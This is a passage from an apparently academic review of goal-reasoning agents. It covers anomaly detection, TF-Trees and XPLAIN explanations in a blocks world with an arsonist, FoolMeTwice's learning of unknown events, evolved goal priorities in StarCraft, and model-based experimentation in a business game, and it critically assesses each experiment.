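The network also replaces the hand-tuned threshold. The agent first runs it on normal data and notes how far the outermost well-established node lies from the origin. Anything beyond that distance counts as an anomaly. In tests on the delivery domain, this method did slightly worse than the best threshold, which could be chosen only by knowing where the anomalies were. When the data contained a stretch without plane unloading and another without truck unloading, the network assigned them to separate sets of nodes, except at the edges of the stretches,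 where most of the data were still normal. The researchers did not run this test on fires.

### A tree that turns a situation into a goal

The last stage produces the goal with a TF-Tree, which combines two learning algorithms, Tilde and FOIL. Tilde learns a decision tree, a series of tests that sorts situations into classes. It extends C4.5, a standard algorithm for learning such trees, to descriptions written in predicate logic. FOIL learns a rule at each leaf of the tree by looking for a combination of conditions that fits the correct examples of a concept and excludes the incorrect ones.

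In one example from the papers, triangle D is on the table with nothing on top of it. The tree tests whether there is a clear object on the table and whether that object is a triangle. Both are true, so the agent reaches a leaf whose rule requires a clear square block. The agent tries different blocks until it finds that C fits, then adopts the goal of putting D on C. If no block had fitted, it would have generated no goal.

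Each training example consists of a state of the world with possible goals that a person has labelled correct or incorrect. Four examples were enough for the tree that responds to fires. To see how so few could suffice, suppose that block A is burning and block B isn't, and that a person labels "extinguish A" correct and "extinguish B" incorrect. FOIL could start from "extinguish any block X", find that this wrongly includes B, and add the condition that X is on fire. The resulting rule applies to every block, whereas T-ARTUE's cases recorded the positions of particular ships and aircraft, which the agent then had to learn to ignore.

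The goals come from human labels, while the anomaly statistics show only that something has changed. Labelling gets harder as the world becomes more complicated, and Paisner and colleagues say that even a minor change in the world requires a new set of examples and a new tree.

They also call the mapping naïve because the same state always leads to the same goal, whatever the context. When they introduce the problem, they suggest that a second fire soon after the first should make a supervisor suspect a longer-term threat. The tree can't support this inference because its only input is the present state, so it selects the same goal for a repeated fire as for the first.

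### An explanation written in advance

The other route uses XPLAIN, a program that Cox and Burstein built on an earlier story-understanding system. XPLAIN tries to connect events into a single causal account and focuses on those its criteria mark as interesting. It ignores routine events, such as picking up a triangle. A burning block counts as interesting because XPLAIN classes it as a violent action.

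XPLAIN then retrieves an explanation pattern, a general causal structure that people have written in advance. In the arsonist pattern, a criminal lights an object with an ignition device, which produces heat, and the heat, oxygen and fuel together make the object burn. The agent substitutes the burning block for the object and looks for a cause it can remove. The earliest cause in the chain is the act of lighting, which the agent could prevent by removing either the ignition device or the person. It chooses the person and adopts the goal of apprehending the arsonist.

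A different explanation would have led to a different goal. Explaining only the chemistry of the fire might suggest removing the oxygen, which would put out this fire but not prevent later ones. Paisner and colleagues also mention that poor safety conditions can cause fires, in which case there would be no arsonist to arrest.

### Three builders compared

Three versions of the agent ran for 1,000 time steps each. The first worked through a fixed list of building goals and ignored fires. The second used TF-Trees, which produced a goal to extinguish the fire when something was burning and the next building goal otherwise. The third combined TF-Trees with XPLAIN.

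The overall score gave one point for each block in a completed tower that was not on fire at that moment. Completing a tower automatically put out all fires.

| Agent | Response to fire | Towers completed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals | None | Most | About 238 |
| TF-Trees | Put it out | Fewest | 367 |
| TF-Trees and XPLAIN | Apprehend the arsonist | Nearly as many as with fixed goals | 584 |

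The baseline score of 238 follows from the percentages in the papers, which put 367 at 54.2% above the baseline. The papers also describe 584 as 245.4% better, but it is 245.4% *of* the baseline, or 145.4% better.

The agent that ignored fires lost points because most of its towers were burning when it finished them. The agent with TF-Trees built fewer towers because it kept stopping to put out fires. The agent with XPLAIN paused building early in the run to catch the arsonist and could then devote all its time to building. Its fire prevalence, the number of burning blocks summed over every step of the run, was only 2.

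These results fit the claim that the learned association led the agent to put out fires, while the explanation led it to the arsonist who caused them. But the actions spent on firefighting can account for nearly all of the difference between 367 and 584. If the arsonist starts 0.4 fires per step and each takes one action to put out, firefighting uses about 40% of the agent's actions and leaves 60% for building. The agent with TF-Trees scored 63% as much as the agent that caught the arsonist.

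The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on a probability that the researchers set to 0.4 so that fires would matter without stopping construction. By the same reasoning, the gap would be only about 5% at a probability of 0.05.

The number of actions an arrest takes also matters. A total fire prevalence of 2 means that the agent must have caught the arsonist within a few steps of the first fire. If an arrest took 50 actions and the arsonist started only ten fires in 1,000 steps, the agent would do better to keep putting out the fires.

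### Whether explanation made the difference

People had given XPLAIN a pattern that connected fires to an arsonist, while the people who labelled examples for the TF-Tree marked only extinguishing the fire as correct. If they had labelled "apprehend the arsonist" as the right goal whenever a block was burning, and the state description had included the arsonist, the tree could probably have learned to choose the same goal. The experiment shows that arresting the arsonist was the better goal in this world, but it doesn't show that an agent needs an explanation to choose it.

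The experiments also did not test whether explanation works better than a fixed association. Every fire was arson, so a rule that always linked fire to arrest would have been right every time. A fairer comparison would include some worlds where an arsonist sets the fires and others where they start by accident. An agent that could use evidence to tell these apart would have an advantage over one that always responded the same way. But with only the arsonist pattern, XPLAIN would send the agent to look for an arsonist even when the fire was accidental.

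Feedback might also let an agent find the better goal without an explanation. A TF-Tree learns from labels and gets no feedback on the results of its goals. LGDA also works without explanations, but it learns from long-run reward. If its list of goals had included the arrest, LGDA could have tried that goal, gone hundreds of steps without a fire, and raised the goal's value. It would still have no explanation of why the arrest worked, so it would have to learn again if the cause of the fires changed.

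If the cause is visible, a simple comparison of situations may be enough. Bobrow and colleagues, in the same workshop volume, describe a simulated driver that loses control on ice. It switches to safety goals until it regains control, then compares the road with earlier ones where it had no trouble. The difference is the ice, so the driver adds ice to its list of hazards and steers around the next patch. The agent in the blocks world couldn't do this, because nothing it could observe distinguished a world with an arsonist from one with faulty wiring.

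We can conclude even less from the comparison about the anomaly statistics. A TF-Tree takes the state of the world as input, and that state includes any burning block, so the tree could produce the right goal without the A-distance or the clusters. A detector that waits for the distribution to shift may also be too slow. In the example with 50-step windows and a threshold of 0.4, it would report an anomaly only after 21 steps with a fire. The agent with XPLAIN had so little fire in total that it must have reacted much faster than that. In the 2013 paper, the researchers say they want to repeat the results in a domain with "a more convincing role for the data side". They planned to use a robot that stacks real blocks, where observations are noisy and towers fall over.

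They also call combining statistical and explanatory methods a major contribution, but they did not test an agent with XPLAIN and without the learned trees. The trees' building goals followed the same cycle as the fixed list, so an agent with that list and XPLAIN would probably have scored about as well as the combined agent.

A change detector also reports welcome changes as readily as harmful ones, a limitation this experiment could not expose. Paisner and colleagues stress that many anomalies are not problems. Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, later defined a problem as a state of the world that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions. By this definition, the fires were hardly a problem, since the agent that ignored them could still use burning blocks and completed the most towers. They were a problem only because the researchers' score penalised them. An agent would need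 to know the purpose of its towers to recognise by itself that the fires mattered.

The papers give one score for each agent, without showing how much it would vary between runs. In 2013, the researchers called their results "illustrative rather than probative", which seems right for a domain with one kind of surprise, one cause and a remedy that always works.

They also suggested using explanation patterns to generate goals more widely, because labelled examples would have to cover most of the situations the agent might face. The agent would look up the conditions that an anomaly depends on and adopt the goal of removing one of them. The researchers expected that working out how the agent should choose which condition to remove would take extensive research. Somebody would also have to write the patterns, unless the agent could learn about hidden causes from its own failed explanations,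 as FoolMeTwice does.

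## Learning about unknown events from failed explanations: FoolMeTwice

XPLAIN traced the fires to an arsonist because somebody had written the arsonist pattern for it. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) describes FoolMeTwice, an extension of ARTUE that adds causes to its own planning model. When FoolMeTwice cannot explain what it has observed, it infers that its model lacks an exogenous event. It estimates when the event occurred, looks for the conditions that triggered it, and uses the learned event model in later plans and explanations.

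### Explaining by revising a history

In May 2005, the operators of NASA's rover Opportunity noticed that it was covering less ground than expected as it crossed a dune on Mars. They could not see its surroundings properly, but they concluded that it was stuck in loose soil and planned how to free it. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) uses this case to introduce an algorithm that reasons similarly. FoolMeTwice uses an extended version of the algorithm.

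In DiscoverHistory, an explanation is a history that contains the agent's actions and observations, the exogenous events the agent believes occurred, and its assumptions about the initial state. Events are deterministic, so an event occurs as soon as all its preconditions hold, and it may trigger further events. The world is unpredictable only because the agent cannot observe some facts, such as whether there is a pit under the sand.

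A history is inconsistent if a fact changes but no occurrence in the history changes it. Formally, an inconsistency is a triple (p, o, o′), where the fact p is false after an occurrence o and true before a later occurrence o′, and no occurrence between them involves p. A plausible history has no inconsistencies. Every event in it must also have a trigger, every event whose preconditions hold must appear in it, and simultaneous events must not contradict each other.

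For example, suppose a rover at location L0 receives an order to drive east to L1. According to its model it arrives, but the next observation puts it at L0. DiscoverHistory can revise the history in three ways:

- It can add an event. A second move could have taken the rover away from L1 again. But a move event requires the rover to be attempting to move, and the first event ended that attempt, so this revision creates a new inconsistency.
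- It can remove an event it had inferred. If the rover never reached L1, the observation makes sense. But the agent then has to say which precondition of the move failed. Two of the candidates are that the rover was at L0 and that there was no pit there.
- It can assume a different initial value for a fact it cannot observe. The agent cannot observe pits, so it may assume that there was one at L0 from the start.

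The agent gets a consistent history by removing the move and assuming there is a pit. In this history the rover is stuck, so the agent makes a new plan, which can start with digging the rover out.

In the 2012 experiments, an agent with DiscoverHistory achieved 78.7% of its goals in a rover domain and 76.0% in a satellite domain, compared with 65.3% and 52.5% for a version that replanned without explaining. The agent's model already described the events behind the failures in these domains, so the agent only had to infer hidden facts. If the model had not included pits, no assumption about the initial state would have explained why the rover was stuck.

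### Two kinds of surprise

In an earlier paper on FoolMeTwice (2013), Molineaux and Aha distinguish surprises that contradict only the agent's expectations from those that also contradict its model. Their examples come from the novel *The Princess Bride*, in which Westley and Buttercup cross a fire swamp full of unfamiliar dangers. If Westley knows about fire spouts but assumes there isn't one behind the next tree, a burst of flame contradicts his expectations, and he can resolve the contradiction by changing that assumption. If he has never heard of fire spouts, no assumption about what lies behind the tree would have led him to expect the flame, so it also contradicts his model.

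More precisely, an observation contradicts the model if it conflicts with the model's expectations under every possible set of assumptions about hidden facts. An agent can rarely check every set. In a 6×6 grid where any location may hide mud, there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible arrangements. FoolMeTwice therefore searches for a consistent history and, if it cannot find one, takes this as a sign that its model is incomplete.

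### Finding when the unknown event happened

To learn about an unknown event, the agent needs to know when it probably occurred. The extended DiscoverHistory can insert a patch into the history. A patch is an imaginary event whose only precondition is that some fact p is false and whose only effect is to make p true. It changes no other fact, so it never creates a new inconsistency. But it doesn't explain anything, and the agent still counts the patched history as inconsistent.

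With enough revisions, the agent could make any history fit its observations, so it assigns each revision a penalty and accepts the history with the lowest total.

| Revision | Cost |
|---|---|
| Add or remove a known event, or assume a different initial fact | 1 |
| Abandon an event the agent learned earlier | 5 |
| Patch an inconsistency | 10 |

Suppose one history needs two patches and another needs one patch and four ordinary revisions. The first costs 20 and the second 14, so the agent accepts the second. These costs reflect the assumption that a known event is a more plausible cause than an unknown one. With the numbers Molineaux and Aha chose, the agent accepts up to nine additional ordinary revisions to avoid one patch.

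A patch shows what changed and roughly when, but not why. If Buttercup is safe at one observation and sinking at the next, the patch lies between the two. The interval can be much longer if the agent cannot observe the change immediately. The unknown event may also have caused the surprise indirectly, by triggering other events that the model does include.

The search requires a lot of computation. At each step the agent typically has two to ten possible revisions, and it can make up to 50 in a row. Even with two options per step, there would be about 10¹⁵ sequences of that length. Each search took less than 600 seconds in the 2014 experiments, and less than 60 seconds in the 2013 experiments, which had a limit of 20 revisions.

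### From patches to a learned event

Molineaux and Aha adapted FOIL, the rule learner used in the TF-Trees, to find the conditions of the unknown event. FoolMeTwice has no human labels, so it gets its examples from the patched histories.

The adapted version, FOIL-PS, works with projected states, each of which lists all the facts that the agent believes were true at one point in a history. For each patch, the agent collects the projected states between the two contradictory occurrences. At least one of these states should have triggered the unknown event, but the agent doesn't know which, so it groups them in a "bag". It makes a bag for every patch with the same effect across all the scenarios it has completed. It treats all the remaining projected states as negative examples, because a deterministic event would have occurred in them if its conditions had held.

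FOIL-PS then searches for a condition that holds in at least one state from every bag and in no negative state. It starts with the condition that the effect isn't true yet and adds one fact at a time.

In the paper's example, Buttercup suddenly starts to sink, and no event in the agent's model could cause this. The agent adds a patch with the effect (sinking-rapidly Buttercup). The paper lists two of the projected states. In the first, Buttercup is in her house and Westley is in the stable. In the second, which may have triggered the event, she is under a tree on sandy ground and he is on the path. The table adds an invented state between them, in which she is still on the path but the agent already knows about the sand.

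| Condition | In the house (negative) | On the path (negative) | Under the tree (possible trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttercup is not sinking | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| She is not sinking, and there is sand somewhere | Does not hold | Holds | Holds |
| She is not sinking, and there is sand where she is | Does not hold | Does not hold | Holds |

The last condition is the one FOIL-PS finds in the paper. FoolMeTwice turns it into this event:

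- **Name:** new-event51
- **Conditions:** (not (sinking-rapidly Buttercup)), (location Buttercup ?loc), (sandy-location ?loc)
- **Effect:** (sinking-rapidly Buttercup)

The variable ?loc can stand for any place, so the agent will now expect Buttercup to sink wherever she steps on sand. But the event applies only to Buttercup, because its effect is the exact fact that the agent failed to explain. The agent would have to learn separately that Westley can sink too.

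FOIL chooses facts by their information gain, which is high when adding a fact excludes many negative states and keeps most of the possible triggers. Some useful facts have no gain by themselves. For example, adding (location Buttercup ?loc) excludes nothing, since Buttercup is always somewhere, but it introduces the place that (sandy-location ?loc) then tests. FOIL-PS allows such facts but looks first for conditions that need as few of them as possible. It never adds a fact with negative gain.

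Sometimes no single condition covers every bag, perhaps because people can sink in both sand and bogs. FOIL-PS then finds several conditions, and the agent makes a separate event from each.

### How the agent drops a wrong event

After a single scenario, many wrong conditions may fit the examples. If Buttercup had never stood on the path near the sand, the agent would have no negative state to rule out the second condition in the table, and might learn that she sinks whenever there is sand anywhere.

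In the next scenario, she walks along a road beside a sandy bank. The agent predicts that she will sink, but she keeps walking. If the agent can see the sand, it can't explain the failure by assuming the sand isn't there. It could keep the learned event and add a patch that stops her sinking, at a cost of 10. Abandoning the event has a cost of 5, so the agent abandons it and relearns what causes sinking. The state on the road is now a negative example, which rules out the old condition.

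The cost of 5 for abandoning an event is a compromise. If it were higher than the cost of a patch, the agent would keep the wrong event and invent a second one to cancel it. If it were only 1, the agent might discard a good event when a hidden fact had caused the prediction to fail. Even at 5, the agent can keep some wrong events. If the sand were hidden, for example, the agent could assume, at a cost of 1, that there was none nearby. It would then keep the wrong event until it met a case that it could not explain at such a low cost.

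A learned event can also be too narrow. Suppose the agent has learned that Buttercup sinks in sand under trees, and she then sinks in a sandy clearing. No event in the model explains this, so the new history contains another patch. FoolMeTwice removes every learned event with that effect and learns again from the examples in all its scenarios. The clearing adds a second bag, and a condition that mentions sand but not trees covers both bags.

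FoolMeTwice updates its model only after completing a scenario, so it can fail to anticipate the same unknown event several times within that scenario.

### Broken lenses and hidden mud

Molineaux and Aha tested FoolMeTwice in two simulated, deterministic domains. Each contained one event that was missing from the agent's planning model.

In the first domain, Satellites, three satellites carry 12 instruments between them and have to take five images. Turning a satellite takes one unit of time and repairing a lens takes ten. The unknown event breaks a satellite's lens when the satellite photographs an object that is too bright. The agent cannot observe brightness directly, but bright objects cause a visible lens flare during calibration.

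In the second, MudWorld, a robot crosses a 6×6 grid in which each location has a 40% chance of being muddy. The robot moves at half speed while it is in mud. It cannot see mud, but it receives a related observation when it enters a location next to a muddy one. Its initial model doesn't include the effect of mud on speed, so it has no reason to avoid mud. If a dry location takes one unit of time to cross and a muddy one takes two, a four-step route with three muddy locations takes seven units, while a dry six-step detour takes six.

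The researchers generated 50 training scenarios and 25 test scenarios for each domain. In each of ten replications, they trained FoolMeTwice on five scenarios and measured how long it took to complete the test scenarios. They compared it with a version that did not learn and one that had the complete model.

In both domains, FoolMeTwice achieved more than 90% of the possible gain within five training scenarios. For example, if the non-learning version had taken 100 units of time and the version with the complete model 60, FoolMeTwice would have needed less than 64. After one training scenario, it did significantly better than with its initial model (p < .05). In the 2013 experiment, which used an easier MudWorld where the robot could see mud in adjacent locations, FoolMeTwice matched the version with the complete model after two scenarios.

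The agent may learn this quickly partly because a single trip across the grid supplies several examples. Each unexpected slowdown gives it a set of possible triggers, and the steps at normal speed give it negative examples. Each domain also contained only one unknown event. With several, the agent might have to separate overlapping effects and would probably need more experience.

The experiments measured how long the agent's plans took, not whether it had learned the right events. Molineaux and Aha chose this measure because several different models may make the same accurate predictions. They also note that even an inaccurate model may improve an agent's plans. A robot that wrongly learned that it slows down *next to* mud would still tend to keep away from mud and save time. Its performance would then not reliably show whether the learned event could predict the robot's behavior elsewhere.

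The researchers did not compare FoolMeTwice with other learning agents, mainly because those agents do not try to learn exogenous events. But they acknowledge that a program such as LAMP, which learns the conditional effects of an agent's actions, might do well on the same tasks. "Taking an image breaks the lens if the object is too bright" can describe either an effect of an action or an event. The 2012 paper gives a good reason to model events separately. Many different actions and events can trigger the same event, so a model that uses conditional effects can grow exponentially with the number of events. But these experiments had only one unknown event, so they could not show whether that advantage matters in practice.

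Better plans also did not always take less computation. The number of failed explanations tended to fall as FoolMeTwice trained, and its learning time appeared to decrease in MudWorld. In Satellites, tasks finished sooner in simulated time, but the program's real execution time rose at first because some of the early learned events were inefficient to compute with. An agent on a real ship would have to account for both kinds of time.

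### What it cannot learn

FoolMeTwice can learn only deterministic events whose conditions are true or false. The fires in the burning blocks experiment do not fit this restriction, because an arsonist chooses to set them and they start at random. The states just before a fire may look the same as states that no fire follows. FOIL-PS would then find only a coincidental condition, such as which block the agent was holding, which later fires would probably contradict. Even if the fires followed a pattern, the agent could describe their cause only with predicates it already had. If none of those predicates referred to an arsonist, the agent could not infer that one existed.

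The agent also cannot learn numeric conditions, such as a wind speed above 30 knots, or continuous processes, though other researchers have worked on repairing the numeric parts of planning models. One of Molineaux and Aha's motivating examples is an underwater vehicle that detects an oil plume it has no model for. Its default response might be to surface and report the oil, which would take hours. If it first learned how the plume spreads, it could look for the source, but FoolMeTwice could not learn this model because the spread is a continuous process.

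The agent can also learn an event that it doesn't need. When its search reaches the depth limit without finding a consistent history, it assumes that something unknown happened, even though a deeper search might have explained the observation with the existing model. Later scenarios may expose the mistake.

The opposite mistake, failing to learn about an unknown event that did occur, may be harder to notice. Ambiguous observations sometimes allow a history that is consistent but wrong, so the agent sees no reason to learn. For example, a robot whose model included intermittent engine faults could explain every slowdown in mud as another fault. Adding known causes to a model can therefore make a new cause easier to miss, even though it makes the model more complete.

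Later research has addressed some of these restrictions separately. Molineaux and Aha extended DiscoverHistory to domains with several agents. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns about processes that involve delay and chance, such as a jug filling under a running tap. For each process, the robot learns how strongly the conditions favour the effect and how long the effect is likely to take.

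To find a process, their system cuts recordings of the robot's experience into clips that each end in a change, and groups the clips by what changed. For each group, a large language model proposes a few possible processes, and the system picks the one that best balances fit to the data with simplicity. It can also add predicates to its initial vocabulary, each a short program that tests for a feature in the robot's observations. In five simulated tabletop environments, the learned models helped the robot solve new tasks and outperformed a range of baselines. However, each task came with a goal, so the robot didn't have to decide what to pursue.

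More recent research on hidden facts includes *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet et al., 2026), which presents a method for learning models of the agent's own actions from sequences in which some images are missing or don't fully show the state of the world. The method doesn't learn models of exogenous events.

### From a learned event to a different goal

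The FoolMeTwice experiments also gave the agent its goals, either a set of images to take or a destination to reach. The agent found more efficient ways to achieve them, but Molineaux and Aha did not test whether it chose better goals. A GDA agent uses its planning model to compute expectations and explanations, so adding a learned event to the model could change both and, through them, the agent's goals.

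Suppose ship1's model doesn't include the effect of swell on speed. On its first voyage through heavy swell, the ship falls behind, and the agent can't find a consistent history. It patches in the fact that the ship is slow, compares the states before the slowdown with the rest of the voyage, and learns that heavy swell slows ship1.

On the next voyage, the agent can see heavy swell along its route and may plan a way around it. If it cannot avoid the swell, it expects to be slow, so arriving late at the waypoint no longer counts as a discrepancy and it does not reconsider its goal. This avoids unnecessary deliberation if the swell is harmless. But if the swell is the first sign of a storm, the more accurate expectation could make the agent less safe. On the first voyage, the delay gave it an occasion to consider sheltering, but now it sails on because everything is going as predicted.

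If the agent can't see the swell, the slowdown still surprises it, but the agent can now explain it by assuming heavy swell at the ship's position. This assumption has a cost of only 1, and the agent passes the resulting belief on to goal formulation. If an expert has written a principle for sheltering when the agent believes a ship is in heavy swell, the agent now adopts that goal. It would not have done so before learning the event, because it had no reason to infer the swell from the ship's speed.

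Someone who had read the principles in advance would have known that sheltering was a possible goal, but not that a drop in speed could lead to it. Learning the event cannot give the agent a new goal, because FoolMeTwice still formulates goals with hand-written rules. If no rule mentions swell, the agent will be able to explain why the ship is late but will still head for port.

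## Learning how much each goal matters

Even if a rule did generate the goal of sheltering from the swell, ship1 would turn back only if that goal outranked delivering its cargo. ARTUE's experts wrote the importance of each goal into its principles, and T-ARTUE's expert supplied it as an intensity, as Powell and colleagues describe. Other agents start with a fixed list of goals and learn how to rank them.

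In an invented example, an agent controlling ship1 calculates each goal's priority by multiplying its weight (how much the goal matters in general) by its current urgency, between 0 and 1. Delivering the cargo has a weight of 5 and an urgency of 0.8, so its priority is 4.0. Rendering aid to ship2 has a weight of 4 and an urgency of 0.9, so its priority is 3.6, and ship1 continues with its delivery. If learning raises the weight of rendering aid to 4.4, its priority becomes 3.96, which is still too low to change the agent's decision. If the weight reaches 4.5, the priority becomes 4.05, and ship1 turns around to help ship2.

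Rendering aid was on ship1's list of goals all along, but the planner works only on the top goal, so a goal has no effect until it reaches the top. An observer could therefore easily conclude that ship1 had acquired a new goal.

Aha describes a real underwater vehicle that works this way. It uses hand-written rules to formulate goals and give each one a priority, and it plans only for the goal with the highest priority. In tests, the vehicle was surveying an area when it detected sonar pings from a simulated surface vessel. It inferred that the vessel was hostile, retreated to a safe point, and resumed the survey once the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water. If the rules had given retreating a lower priority than surveying, the vehicle could have detected the pings, explained them and formulated the goal of retreating, but still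 carried on surveying.

In 2018, Aha listed methods for learning goal priorities among the topics that needed more attention. His example was a StarCraft agent that Young and Hawes described in *Evolutionary Learning of Goal Priorities in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (2012).

### Drives that generate more goals than the agent can afford

Young and Hawes's agent gets its goals from drives. Each drive has a condition the designers want to hold and one or more goals that would help meet it. The drive's agitation measures how far the game is from meeting the condition, and when agitation reaches a threshold, the drive generates its goals. For example, if the condition were "20 workers" and the threshold were a shortage of four, an agent with 14 workers would get the goal of training more.

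The agent has a drive for every type of unit and building it can make, and together these drives generate goals to produce as much as possible of everything. The agent therefore has to manage more than 40 goals, whereas an earlier system with a similar design had two. It assumes that it can pursue all of them at once, and if it finds that it lacks the resources, it commits what it has to the goals with the highest priorities. Young and Hawes call the set of priorities, one for each goal, a priority profile.

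Resources are nearly always short, so the profile amounts to a strategy. An agent that ranks a factory above a second barracks can build tanks a few minutes later. It had the goal of building tanks from the start but could not pursue it until then, so one early difference in rank can determine which other goals the agent can pursue for the rest of the game.

Like EISBot's designers, Young and Hawes used records of expert play, but for a narrower purpose. They analysed logs of professional matches and found that players tend to attack with small forces early in the game, large forces in the middle, and medium-sized forces of more powerful units towards the end. They used this pattern to write a drive that launches an attack when the army is large enough for the current stage of the game.

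### Evolving a profile

At first, a person wrote the agent's profile. This was difficult because the right priority for one goal depends on the others, so a small change can disrupt a whole strategy. Young and Hawes then used a genetic algorithm, which scores each candidate solution in a population and forms the next generation by combining and randomly altering the candidates, favouring those with high scores.

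An agent with 40 random priorities would probably play very badly, so the researchers started from five profiles that people had worked out by trial and error. They made small random changes to the priorities in these profiles and filled the first generation with the resulting variants. This is a form of case injection, which gives a genetic algorithm stored solutions to build on.

Each profile played against StarCraft's built-in AI on seven maps. Its fitness was based on the game's own score, which includes resources gathered, buildings constructed and enemy units killed. A player can have a high score and still lose, so the researchers gave enemy units killed 30% more weight than the other components and added a bonus of the same size for winning.

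They ran 1,000 generations, or just over 250,000 games. A game can take an hour at normal speed, but they finished in about three weeks by running many accelerated games in parallel on a network of computers.

### Changing profile during a game

Training produced a database of profiles, their scores and observations from their games, such as map size, the time of the opponent's first attack and the first military units the opponent used. During a new game, the agent compares its observations so far with these records to find profiles that did well in similar conditions.

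If the agent always switched to the profile with the highest score, each new observation might change its course. It could start a factory, abandon it for a second base and then abandon that too. Young and Hawes call this thrashing. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) describes a similar problem, "motive fluttering", in agents based on PSI, a psychological theory of motivation. Satisfying one of these agents' needs may increase another, so the agent can cycle between them.

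To limit thrashing, the StarCraft agent weighs three factors for each candidate profile: how its score compares with the current profile's, how many priority changes it would require, and how closely its recorded observations match the present game. People set the weights of these factors to favour small changes and close matches.

In the table's invented example, the agent takes the total gain in score and subtracts one point for each change and ten points for each mismatched observation.

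| Possible switch | Gain in score | Changes | Mismatches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current profile to A | 80 | 30 | 6 | −10 |
| Current profile to B | 30 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Later, from B to A | 50 | 25 | 1 | 15 |

Profile A has the best score, but the agent first moves to B, which is similar to what it is already doing. It switches to A only after scouting shows that the game resembles those in which A did well.

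The number of changes is only a rough guide to how much the agent's behaviour will change. A new profile that doubled every priority would change all 40 numbers but not the ranking. In the ship example, changing one weight was enough to turn the ship around.

### Results in StarCraft

Young and Hawes compared three versions of the agent over 10,000 games against randomly chosen built-in opponents, on three maps they had not used for training. They also repeated the 300-game test from the 2010 paper on EISBot.

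| Agent | Priorities | Wins in the 10,000-game test | Wins in the 300-game test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One hand-written profile | 53% | 54% |
| Static-Learned | One learned profile, chosen at the start of the game | 59% | 58% |
| Dynamic | Learned profiles, switched during the game | 68% | 66% |
| EISBot (2010) | Hand-written rules | – | 73% |

In the larger test, using a learned profile added six percentage points and switching during the game added another nine. The researchers didn't test an agent that switched between the five handmade profiles, so some of the benefit of switching may not depend on learning.

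Dynamic's average score was 109% higher than Static's, but it won only about 28% more games. This is partly because a win rate can't exceed 100%, while scores have no limit. The genetic algorithm also selected mainly for score, so it could favour profiles that gathered and built a lot without winning.

EISBot did better than all three versions, but its seven-point lead over Dynamic could be due to chance, with only 300 games each. It also played a different race. Young and Hawes attribute part of the gap to their agent's poor control of individual units in battle, which changing its priorities would not fix. All these opponents were fairly weak, since a competent human player should beat the built-in AI almost every time. An early version of their agent, with a hand-written profile, did relatively poorly against other programs in a 2011 competition.

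### Priorities that reflect what the agent is good at

The most interesting strategy the agent learned combined Goliaths, large walking machines that shoot, with medics, who cannot attack. Medics can heal other medics but not machines, so players normally pair them with soldiers. But a hand-coded rule kept the agent's units close together as they moved, so the small medics ended up surrounding the Goliaths and healed one another while the Goliaths fired over them.

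The high priority for medics therefore depended on how this particular agent moved its army. Young and Hawes conclude that the algorithm evolved strategies that suited the skills the agent already had, and that an agent needs to know its own abilities in order to learn well.

This makes a learned priority hard to interpret. If ship1 were bad at rescues and learned its weights from a score, it would give rescues a low weight, even if its owners considered them more important than any cargo. The agents in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* give each need a weight for its importance, and separately account for a plan's chance of success and their own general competence, which they update as they succeed or fail. A designer could then see whether such an agent neglects rescues because it undervalues them or because it expects to fail, and in the second case could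 train it to carry them out better.

Young and Hawes also explain that learning took so many games because the value of one priority depends on others, an effect biologists call epistasis. For example, a high priority for tanks is useless if the factory that makes them has a low priority. The genetic algorithm had no information about such relationships, so it could find good combinations only by trying them.

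### Six trials with a model of the trade-offs

An agent that knows how its goals are related can learn from far fewer games. Hinrichs and Forbus (2019), in *Experimentation in a Model-Based Game*, tested one on a game in which the player manages a small printing company, with no opponent and no element of chance. The player starts with $50,000 and three employees, and decides whom to hire, fire, train, promote or give a raise. The player wins if the company survives 20 months without going bankrupt or ending with a negative cash flow.

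The agent starts with a qualitative model of the game, which describes the direction of each effect but not its size. In the model, a raise increases an employee's salary, which improves the employee's attitude but also increases labour costs. The researchers derived the model by hand from the game's equations. It covers 37 types of quantity and 53 influences.

A program uses this model to work backwards from winning and produce a network of goals, each to maximise or minimise some quantity. Hinrichs and Forbus had described a related method in *Beyond the Rational Player* (2013), where an agent builds a hierarchy of goals from learned knowledge. The program also finds trade-offs by looking for quantities that help the company in one way and hurt it in another. It found three: salaries, training and the number of employees.

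Each goal has an activation, which is its share of the agent's effort. Winning has an activation of 100%, which the agent by default divides evenly among the subgoals at each level of the network. Activation limits how often the agent acts on a goal. If maximising salaries has an activation of 20%, the agent gives raises to one fifth of the employees, starting with the most underpaid.

To adjust a trade-off between two competing goals, the agent plays two games, one favouring each goal, for example with splits of 75% to 25% and 25% to 75%. It keeps the split with the better result and can then test nearby splits, a method known as hill climbing. During these games it blocks every action that affects neither goal, so that it can attribute any difference in the result to the split.

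| Trial | Goal with more activation | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low salaries | Nothing | Lost |
| 2 | High salaries | Was free to give raises | Lost |
| 3 | Little training | Nothing | Lost |
| 4 | More training | Trained an employee in the first month | Lost two months sooner than by doing nothing |
| 5 | Fewer employees | Fired about half the staff | Bankrupt in month 6 |
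| 6 | More employees | Hired two people at the start | Won |

Six trials were enough because the model reduced the problem to three ratios. The game has 212 quantities once the model is applied to seven possible employees, and most can take any value from 0 to 100. A learner without the model would have to discover which quantities matter and which actions affect them.

The number six depends more on the order of the trials than on how fast the agent learned. The agent carried nothing over from one trial to the next, so it would have won on its first attempt if it had started with the last trial. It also never got as far as fine-tuning a split, but Hinrichs and Forbus say this would not have improved its performance much.

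The researchers acknowledge that testing one trade-off at a time also assumes the trade-offs are independent. With ten trade-offs and two settings for each, this method takes 20 trials instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. But it can give the wrong answer if, for instance, training helps only in a company that is also hiring.

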